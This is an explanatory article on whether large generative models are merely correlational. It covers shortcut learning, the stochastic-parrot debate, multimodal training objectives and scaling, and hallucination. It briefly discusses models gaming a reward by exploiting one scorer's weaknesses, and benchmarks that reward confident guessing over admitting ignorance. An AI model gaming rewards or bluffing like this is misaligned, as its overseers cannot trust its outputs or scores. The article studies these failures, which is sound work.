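# How large generative models fail on text, images and sensor data, and whether they are correlational systems

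## What does it mean to call a model correlational?

Large generative models are neural networks trained to predict missing parts of data, often the next piece. Developers give them enormous amounts of text, images, video or sensor readings and adjust the network to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models and can handle many tasks they weren't specifically built for. They also make mistakes that look very odd to a person. For example, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and asked leading models to count the stripes, and the models answered three.

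Critics argue that the model has learned to associate Adidas with three stripes, because the logo nearly always has three in the training data, and that it gives that number instead of counting. They call such a model "correlational" or a "stochastic parrot", or say that it has statistics and no understanding. This explanation fits the logo example well enough, but it is much harder to say whether it fits the models in general, partly because "correlational" covers several different accusations.

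### The basic vocabulary

Two things are correlated when knowing one helps in guessing the other. The name "Adidas" is correlated with three stripes, and dark clouds are correlated with umbrellas. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound or the readings of a particular sensor. A vision-language model takes in two modalities, images and text, and answers in text. When asked how many stripes a logo has, it can draw on the image or on its prior, which is the answer its training made likely before it received the image. Priors are usually useful. If a photograph of an Adidas logo is blurry, three is an excellent guess, but a prior causes errors when it overrides a clear image.

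A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes many examples. Image classifiers that seemed to recognise cows failed on cows standing on a beach, because they relied on grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then use that hospital's overall pneumonia rate to predict fairly well whether a patient had the disease.

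Ordinary testing does not catch this, and a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on any number of new pictures with the same layout and sizes could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

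A distribution shift exposed the shortcut. This is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Shifts happen by accident whenever a product is used outside the laboratory. Researchers also create them on purpose, as they do in most of the experiments relevant to the critics' charge.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls a model correlational may be talking about how it was trained, how it works inside, what it can learn about causes, or what its words mean.

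The training claim is that the objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, rewards a model only for matching statistical regularities. This is accurate for the first stage of training a language model. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It receives a larger penalty when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so where people write a falsehood more often than the corresponding fact, the objective favours the falsehood.

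Readers can check the claim about training against the training procedure, which for current products includes a second stage. In this stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, human preferences or answers that a program can check. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is a mistake to picture a neutral text predictor with a filter added. Rewarding a model for solving an equation correctly also differs from rewarding it for resembling existing text. A critic can reply that the model is still fitting patterns, now in what earns reward. That may be right, but it is a broader claim than the one about predicting text, and it would also apply to much of animal learning.

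The mechanism claim is that the trained model answers from surface cues, such as which words tend to appear near each other, and has no general procedure for the task. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, call a version of this the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis". They also point out that if "pattern" can mean a regularity at any level of abstraction, then everything a model does is pattern matching and the claim excludes nothing. The claim is therefore testable only if the surface cues are specified.

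The stars and moons example supports the mechanism claim because accuracy falls sharply when the cue changes but the real problem stays the same. Evidence against the claim comes from problems where the surface cues favour a wrong answer and the model still gets the right one. Zimmerman and colleagues built such problems from invented languages. They described each language's rules in English, gave no example sentences, and chose rules that combine features which are rare in or absent from real languages. They then collected 50 outputs per rule from each of four language models, one of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. At least one model clearly followed the description for every rule, and most models did so for most rules. On the hardest translation tasks, some outputs matched the answer key exactly and others were poor. The researchers present these results as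 an existence proof and don't claim that the models have human-like understanding.

A single counterexample can refute the claim that models never do something. It is much weaker evidence against the milder claim that models often rely on surface cues, which has to be tested by counting over many tasks. Correct answers are also limited as evidence, because a sound procedure and a lucky cue can produce the same text. For that reason, some researchers look inside the network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how one team traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin might have produced the same answer. The method works only for some prompts, because people cannot interpret many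 of the internal features it finds.

The causal claim is that a model cannot predict what an intervention would do. Intervening means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. Someone who has only watched a barometer knows that it falls before a storm, but cannot tell from those observations alone whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. The example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who uses it in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) to show that ordinary equations work in both directions while causes work in only one. If a model is asked about an intervention and gives the observed association instead, that supports the claim. Correct predictions about interventions count against the claim if the system is not described in the model's training data, since any model can repeat a textbook's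 sentence about barometers.

The meaning claim is that a model's symbols refer to nothing. On this view, the word "rain" in a model's output is connected to words like "wet" and "umbrella" but not to actual rain. Philosophers call this missing connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for grounding. It is unclear what would count as evidence, because that depends on what reference requires. If it requires an intention to communicate, or a life among the things referred to, then no test score can count against the claim. If it requires only internal states that vary reliably with the things the words stand for, researchers can look for such states. Much of the disagreement about meaning is over which standard to apply, so two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about the claim.

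### Why one claim does not settle another

The most common mistake is to infer a model's mechanism from its training objective. A model trained only to predict the next token may still learn more than surface statistics. Suppose a developer trains a network only on sums, and rewards it only for predicting the digits after the equals sign. This objective is purely correlational. But with enough different sums, memorising them stops being feasible, and adding column by column and carrying digits becomes the better way to reach a low error. One has to test a given network to know whether it has learned to do this.

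It can also be a mistake to infer from a good training objective that a model has learned what was intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters rewarded correct choices, but the rats were making them by the smell of the paint. Rewarding a model for right answers in post-training carries the same risk that it will reach them through unintended cues.

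The causal and meaning claims are also independent of the mechanism claim. A pocket calculator has a completely general procedure for arithmetic, so the mechanism claim is false of it. The causal and meaning claims are true of it, because it doesn't represent causes and its digits stand for apples or dollars only when its user interprets them that way. The pneumonia detector is close to the reverse case. Its inputs were X-rays of real patients, which gave its outputs at least some connection to real chests, but it still relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

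### Where the charge comes from

Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2011, largely for his work in the 1980s on teaching machines to reason with probabilities. By then he had long been studying cause and effect, convinced that probabilities were not enough. In the 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine he said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting", which means finding a curve that passes close to a set of data points. He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He ranks questions about the world by the causal knowledge they require, and he placed deep learning on the lowest level, association. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) restated his objection by contrasting fitting data with interpreting it, which means using the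 data to learn about the processes that generated them.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the problems with ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. In a section on why readers find machine text coherent, it describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Bender, Gebru and colleagues had BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind.

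Their case mixes three of the four claims. They argued that the training data are "only form", which is a claim about training. As evidence about mechanism, they cited experiments in which models did badly once researchers removed spurious cues from the test questions. For the claim about meaning, they relied on an earlier theoretical argument by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for its thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. They also argued that because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, text from a language model cannot rest on any model of the world. This inference goes from a claim about training to a claim about mechanism, and much of the later research in effect tests it.

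Lin observes that the phrase "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for a wide social and technical critique and became a general theory of what language models are. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds to the original view that the models capture how tokens are distributed in text and do not evaluate truth. Some later writers have kept only part of the theory. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) keeps the meaning claim, accepting that the models lack grounding, but gives up the mechanism claim, concluding that the parrot is the wrong picture for models that work through a problem in steps. By November 2026 the phrase was also a joke at the critics' expense. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently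 proved the Riemann Hypothesis" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the mechanism claim for longer than any of them. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so they had never had to produce a final 1. A child who understands this rule has no such trouble. Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate well between the examples they have seen but extrapolate badly beyond them, and that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". His networks had a single hidden layer and were a tiny fraction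 of the size of a current model. He thinks the conclusion still applies to current models, and cites later work by Apple researchers who found that large models broke down on problems far from their training data.

Marcus also frames the idea in terms of meaning in *Statistics versus Understanding*. In one example, he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. Marcus attributes this to words like "absentmindedly" and "thirsty" tending to come before a poisoning in stories, and says the model had no concept of grape juice. The output fits that explanation, but one continuation from one early model cannot establish it.

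Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with classical, rule-based AI, and he regards recent successes as support for it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he credits the success of the coding agent Claude Code to the conventional program around the model, which includes a conditional with 486 branch points. He called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but adds in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Both arguments make it necessary to specify whether the network or the whole product is supposed to be correlational. A network that can run code or consult a proof checker may solve problems that the network alone cannot, so Marcus can accept nearly everything people report about the products and still hold his view of the network inside them.

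Keller and Eisenmann defend the opposing view that a simple objective does not imply simple processing, because learning to predict human text well can lead a network to form concepts and procedures that nobody specified. On this view, abilities come in degrees, and a failure shows the limit of an ability but does not prove that the ability was absent.

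## How does one model learn from text, images and sensor readings?

The same kind of neural network can process a sentence, a photograph and a day of heart-rate readings. Nearly all current large models are transformers, which take in a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. The vectors can come from words, patches of a picture or ten minutes of someone's pulse. To add another type of data, developers need a way to turn it into such a sequence and a training objective that suits it.

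### From raw data to tokens

For text, most developers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into one token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, until common words are single tokens and only rarer words remain in pieces. Every token has a number, and the model looks up a learned vector for that number. The model therefore does not receive the letters of a common word and has to learn its spelling from other text.

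The simplest method for images is to cut the picture into square patches. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so each image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 tokens. Each patch holds 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector, so it doesn't need a fixed list of possible patches.

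A fixed list is useful when the model also has to produce images, because it can then choose the next piece of a picture the way it chooses the next word. *Emu3* (2024) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that works like this. A separate network, trained first, shrinks a 512-by-512 image to a 64-by-64 grid and replaces each cell with one of 32,768 entries in a learned codebook, which turns the image into 4,096 tokens. Each token takes 15 bits, so the image takes under 8 kilobytes, about a hundredth of the size of the raw pixels. The transformer cannot recover any detail lost in this step.

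Sensor readings are already numbers, and the main decision is how long a stretch of readings each token should cover. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google model for data from wearable devices. The model's input is one day of 26 measurements, each with one value per minute, from sensors for pulse, movement, skin conductance, altitude and temperature. Ten minutes of one measurement make one token, which gives 144 tokens per measurement and 3,744 for the day.

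Once everything is a vector, the transformer adds information about position, such as a patch's place in the grid, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. In the first, attention, every token gathers information from other tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them vectors, and token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

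where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Token $i$ then receives the sum of all the values in proportion to their weights, so it takes most from the tokens whose keys match its query. In the second step, a small network processes each token on its own. If a photograph comes first in the sequence and the question "What colour is the banana?" comes after it, the last token can collect information from the patches that show the banana, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token's vector.

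When a model processes a text token, it can use only earlier tokens, since otherwise it could copy the word it has to predict. Many models process an image patch using both earlier and later patches of the same image.

### Four training objectives

The best-known objective is next-token prediction. For a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the model minimises

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

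The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. The loss is 0.105 nats for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 nats for one to which it gave 0.1. This objective suits text, which is discrete and ordered, and it also works for any data that a codebook has made discrete. Emu3 uses it for images and video too. Many vision-language models apply it more narrowly. In the set-up that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, image patches and words form one sequence, but only the words count towards the loss. Such a model never has to predict any part of an image, so it learns about images only what improves its predictions of text.

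Contrastive matching needs pairs, such as photographs with their captions. OpenAI introduced the best-known version, CLIP, in 2021. One network turns each image in a batch into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the others apart. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a learned constant, the loss for $n$ pairs is

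$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when the model can pick the right caption for each image in the batch, and the second when it can pick the right image for each caption. The model does not have to generate the caption or the image, so the method works well with the short, messy captions on web pages. But encoding a detail lowers the loss only if it helps distinguish one pair from another in the batch. If only one image in the batch shows both a dog and a cat, the model can match it to its caption without encoding which animal is chasing the other.

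Diffusion trains a model to remove noise. It suits images, video and sound, whose values are continuous and which a model can generate all at once instead of piece by piece. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, use a variant, flow matching, which mixes a clean image $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,z_0.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the clean image. The model receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and any context, such as a caption, and predicts the direction $v$ that leads from the noise to the image. The loss is the average squared error:

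$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t,t,\text{context})-(z_0-\epsilon)\rVert^2.$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way in the predicted direction. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps. A single step would produce a blur, because many different images are compatible with nearly pure noise, and the squared error is lowest for their average. Each step narrows down the possibilities for the next.

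The fourth objective hides part of the input and makes the model reconstruct it. Xu and colleagues chose it for LSM-2 because wearable data are full of holes. People take the watch off, batteries run down, and devices switch sensors off to save power. Not one of their 1.6 million day-long recordings was complete, and on average 49% of a day was missing. An earlier version of the model filled the gaps with estimates before training, which risks teaching a model to reproduce the estimates. LSM-2 combines two masks instead:

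$$M=M^{\text{inherited}}\lor M^{\text{artificial}}.$$

The model's encoder ignores a patch if the data were missing anyway or if the researchers hid it. The loss is the squared error on the set $A$ of patches that the researchers hid, because only these have a true value to compare with:

$$L=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2.$$

In each recording, one of three things was hidden: a random 80% of the patches, half of the time points across all signals, or half of the signals for the whole day. Hiding time points imitates the gap left when a watch is on a bedside table, and hiding whole signals imitates a sensor that is off.

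The training data covered 40 million hours from 60,440 people. With 80% of patches hidden at random, the model's error was 0.20, against 0.74 for drawing straight lines between the known values. Xu and colleagues then froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier predicted hypertension better than a network trained directly on the task, scoring 0.651 against 0.516 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. It was much worse at telling 20 kinds of exercise apart (0.474 against 0.729). The amount of labelled data may explain the difference. There were about 104,000 labelled examples of exercise but only 1,250 people in the hypertension data, and learning from unlabelled data helps most when labels are scarce.

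The critics' claim about training therefore holds for all four objectives, though they differ in which regularities are worth learning.

### Attaching an image encoder or training on everything together

The most common way to build a vision-language model is to join two existing networks. Developers train an image encoder, often by contrastive matching, and separately train a language model on text. They then add an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model takes as input, and continue training on images with text. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which describes a model from the Korean company Naver, the adapter is a single linear layer. Joining existing networks reuses expensive parts, but the language model has usually processed trillions of tokens of text before its first image.

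Emu3, described in *Nature* in 2026, follows the other design. Its 8 billion parameters started from random values, and it learned from text and images together, with video added in a second stage. A typical training document contains a caption, a note about the resolution, and then the image's tokens. In part of the data the caption comes after the image, so the same objective trains the model both to generate images from descriptions and to describe images. An image has so many tokens that they would dominate the loss, so the developers gave each visual token half the weight of a text token. When people rated images for 100 prompts, Emu3 did better than Stable Diffusion XL and about as well as DALL-E 3, both diffusion models.

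*Emu3.5* (2025) presents a 34-billion-parameter successor to Emu3, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training data came from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage, which the developers turned into still frames interleaved with transcripts of the speech. They started from the weights of Qwen3, an existing language model, so the model is a cross between the two designs, although the paper's title describes it as "native".

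Published models differ in data, size and budget, so comparing Emu3 with an attached model is a poor test of the design itself. Brown and colleagues instead trained every version themselves, on the same data and with the same total computation, including the encoder's. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one, but having no encoder was worse. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the version without an encoder averaged 39.0% on questions about images, compared with 44.4% for the version with one. The gap was widest for reading text and charts (25.2% against 38.2%). Across model sizes, the encoder-free design needed about three times the computation to do as well.

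The extra parameters alone don't explain this. When Brown and colleagues gave the encoder-free model the same number of extra parameters but had text and images share them, its visual scores did not improve. When they reserved those parameters for image tokens and put them in the first eight layers, the score rose to 45.0%. So a model benefits from some early processing only for images, and it matters little whether this happens in a separate encoder. Companies have not settled on whether to use an encoder. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's from scratch, while Google's Gemma 4 has none. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave one to its successor, Inkling 2 Small.

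### Does vision need more data than language?

The models in Brown and colleagues' experiments answered only in text. Tong and colleagues studied models that also generate images. They trained one transformer from scratch with next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images, and added the two losses with three times the weight on the image loss. Only the encoder that supplied the transformer with images was pretrained, and it stayed frozen.

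Tong and colleagues found that text and visual data competed little for the model's capacity, although many researchers had expected them to. A model that learned from text and video predicted new text slightly better than one that learned from the same amount of text alone. Captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, which they attribute to captions being worded differently from ordinary web text. Varied training data also helped models answer questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data answered them better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions.

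The two modalities did differ in how much data they need. With a fixed budget of computation $C$, developers can train a larger model or use more data. Tong and colleagues estimated the best model size $N$ and the best number of tokens $D$ at several budgets and fitted

$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1.$$

For language, $a$ was 0.47 and $b$ was 0.53, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. For vision, $a$ was 0.37 and $b$ was 0.63. If the compute budget grows a hundredfold, the best amount of text grows about 11 times and the best amount of visual data about 18 times. The gap is wider when data is compared with model size, because $D$ grows as $N^{b/a}$, with an exponent of 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision. The ratio of visual data to text that a model needs is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at a billion, and 51 times as high at a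 trillion, though these two figures are extrapolated from much smaller models. In a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, the difference between the two values of $b$ fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, found a smaller difference. Their data exponent was about 0.35 for text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for multimodal data, depending on the mixture. The most likely reason is that their models predicted only the text that goes with images, while Tong and colleagues' models had to reconstruct the images. If so, learning to generate images takes much more data, but learning to describe them may not.

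### How much can an image improve a prediction?

A language model that has already learned from a lot of text can predict captions fairly well without the pictures. This may be why it matters when images are introduced in training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports "vision laziness", in which models that get images late in training come to rely on their language priors. Brown and colleagues similarly found that a model did worse on visual questions when they held images back for the first 25% to 75% of training, even though it received just as many images in total.

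The loss on captions can hide this problem. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, gave models the same 56 billion tokens in different orders. The later the captioned images came, the lower the loss on captions, but the visual test scores showed no consistent improvement. Liew and colleagues suggest that the tests require language as well as vision, and that the late schedules damaged the models' language ability. In the most extreme schedule, the last stage consisted only of captioned images, and the smaller model's loss on ordinary text rose from 3.41 to 6.31 nats. Another possible reason the test scores didn't consistently improve is that much of the loss on a caption has nothing to do with the picture.

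Suppose that the captions in a training set call bananas yellow nine times in ten and green the rest of the time. A model that gets only the words "The banana in the photo is" can do no better than to give "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Its average loss on the colour word is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.095+0.230=0.325\ \text{nats}.$$

A model that also uses the photograph and always predicts the right color with complete confidence has a loss of zero, so the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.325 nats. If the captions were evenly split between yellow and green, the text-only loss would be $\ln 2=0.693$ nats, and the image could reduce it by more than twice as much. If 99 captions in 100 said yellow, the image could reduce the loss by at most 0.056 nats.

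In general, the most an image can save is its mutual information with the answer, given the text:

$$I(Y;V\mid T)=H(Y\mid T)-H(Y\mid T,V).$$

Here $Y$ is the next word, $T$ the text so far and $V$ the image. $H$ is the entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor could reach with the given information. The image lowers the loss by the full 0.325 nats only if it fully determines the colour. If half the photographs were black and white, regardless of the colour of the bananas, the image could lower the average loss by at most 0.163 nats.

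Training therefore gives a model the least incentive to use an image where the prior is strongest, as with the three stripes of the Adidas logo. Averaging also makes the saving hard to see, since 0.325 nats on one word is only 0.016 nats per token in a 20-token caption. Brown and colleagues think a similar effect explains why an earlier comparison by Mustafa Shukor and colleagues found no disadvantage in leaving out the encoder. That comparison averaged the loss over captions, plain text and mixed documents, which hid a difference that was clear in the captions alone.

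With enough data and capacity, a model can still lower its loss by using the photograph, because a model that ignores it has a loss of 2.303 nats on every green banana. The limit applies only to predicting text. Emu3 is also trained to predict the image's own tokens, so learning about pictures can lower its loss regardless of the captions.

### What post-training adds

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on examples of what the developers want, such as questions with good answers. For Emu3.5, this stage used 150 billion tokens from tasks such as editing images, illustrating stories and giving step-by-step instructions.

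Training on preferences also changes the objective. Emu3 generated eight to ten images for each prompt, three people scored every image, and the developers kept the best and the worst. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the best image more probable relative to the worst. People found the new images more attractive and closer to the prompts, but the images matched the statistics of real ones less closely. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of this difference, rose from 12.8 to 19.3.

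In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete outputs $y$ for a prompt $x$, something scores them, and training raises the expected score:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Here the model generates $y$ itself, whereas in pre-training $y$ comes from existing data and the model is trained to make it probable. Nobody needs to have written a good answer beforehand. The reward $r$ can be as simple as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Emu3.5 generates eight outputs for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. During this stage, its average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

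"It only predicts the next token" fairly describes how most language models generate text and the first stage of their training. It no longer describes all of their training, because in reinforcement learning there is no correct next token to predict. The reward depends on the whole output, and a token becomes more likely if it tends to lead to a high reward. The phrase also doesn't describe how Emu3.5 generates images. Its developers adapted it after reinforcement learning to refine all the tokens of an image in parallel, which made image generation about 20 times faster.

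How far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond matching patterns depends on the reward. Many of Emu3.5's rewards come from other neural networks, which rate how attractive an image is, read the text in it, or compare it with the prompt. The developers combined several rewards, partly to keep the model from getting a high score by exploiting the weaknesses of one. A reward based on CLIP measures whether the image matches the prompt by a standard that CLIP learned from matching pictures on the web with their captions.

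## Why do language models state falsehoods fluently?

A hallucination is a confident output that the input or the facts do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

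Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, think language models state falsehoods for a reason more general than next-token prediction. A model that predicts the next token has to continue with a date once it has written "Adam Kalai was born on", but their argument covers any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whatever its architecture. It holds even if everything in that text is true.

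### Writing is at least as hard as classifying

If a model never wrote falsehoods, one could use it to detect them by checking whether it gives a statement a reasonable probability. So a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones must also write some false ones.

To make this precise, let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which contains only valid ones, and half are random picks from $E$. The model accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $c$ of the test, its rate of generating falsehoods is at least

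$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2c-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The third, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The proof considers each kind of mistake in turn. If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates them at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, calibration means that about a tenth of its output also consists of statements it rejects. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this tenth, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest must be falsehoods. These are separate from the falsehoods the model accepts, so the two amounts can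 be added. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

Training on text keeps $\delta$ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability down would lower its loss, so training reduces the excess.

### Facts that appear once

Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, all 365 dates look equally plausible and no classifier could pick out the right one.

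How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it gives a birthday that isn't in the training text. This method of using facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing originated with Alan Turing.

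A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. If it is calibrated, it gives dates for unfamiliar people about as often as the training text does, and it gets one in 365 right by luck. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about

$$0.20\times\frac{364}{365}=0.199.$$

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for $N$ training statements. If a share $s$ of them are facts that appear once, and each question has $m$ wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

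$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The guaranteed minimum error rate approaches 20% only with a lot of data. For a perfectly calibrated model with $s=0.2$ and $m=364$, it is 18% for 100 million birthday statements but under 8% for a million. Some calibrated model can provably do about as well as the bound allows. The average error rate weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so a model can satisfy the bound and still always get Einstein's birthday right.

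This is weak evidence that language models have a special defect. Anyone who had read only those 1,000 statements would not know the same birthdays, and neither would a model that reasoned flawlessly. A person could admit not knowing, but a calibrated base model can output such an admission only about as often as one appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are therefore inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though its output imitates human text poorly.

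The bound does support the critics' claim that the training objective rewards matching text, not truth. Truth plays almost no role in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version treats any statement in the distribution of documents as a "fact". A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out.

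Language models also make errors that do not come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Spelling out the word fixed this error, but a better procedure could not have supplied a birthday the model did not know.

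### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" does. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who want the highest scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

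Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, and did not train models under both scoring rules to measure the difference. But willingness to abstain clearly has a large effect on how often models hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% of them and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half of the questions,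 and abstaining that often makes a model much less useful.

### How often current models hallucinate

Hallucination rates depend on the questions asked and on the denominator used. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

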